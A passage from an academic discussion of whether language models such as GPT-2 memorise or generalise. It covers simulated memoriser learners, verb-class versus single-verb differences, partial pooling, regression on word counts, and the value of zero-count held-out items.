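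| k | Classes differ first | Single verbs differ first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

(In the remaining simulations, both differences appeared together or the tests didn't detect either.)

The memorisers show a difference between classes because the data contain one. Verbs of giving tend to come before similar words, so separate records for *give* and *sell* end up similar. Whether differences between classes or between single verbs appear first then depends on the tests. A verb passes the test for classes if it is closer to its own class than to the other, so even tiny differences can be enough. The test for single verbs requires the differences to exceed a fixed size, so a cautious learner takes longer to pass it.

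Houghton and Kapatsinski accept that this doesn't show that GPT-2 is a memoriser. They suggest that partial pooling could make it behave like a cautious learner, and they don't count pooling as evidence of abstraction. But a model that pools uses information from other contexts, which their simulated learners cannot do, and a correct answer that depends on this information is generalised under the counterfactual definition.

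The same problem can arise in a regression on counts. A memoriser could produce an effect of a general pattern, such as regularity or the abstract preference for word order, because the items it has stored follow the pattern too. Including the counts as predictors helps only if they measure the model's experience accurately, since whatever they miss can look like an effect of the general pattern. Conversely, a positive slope for log count does not prove pure memorisation, because a model that pools data across items also relies more on an item's own data when the item is common.

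Items with a count of zero are therefore worth including even when exposure is a matter of degree. Houghton and Kapatsinski's memoriser gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability for a verb it has never encountered. Such a learner could not have produced the right plural for 70% of the held-out nouns in the invented example.
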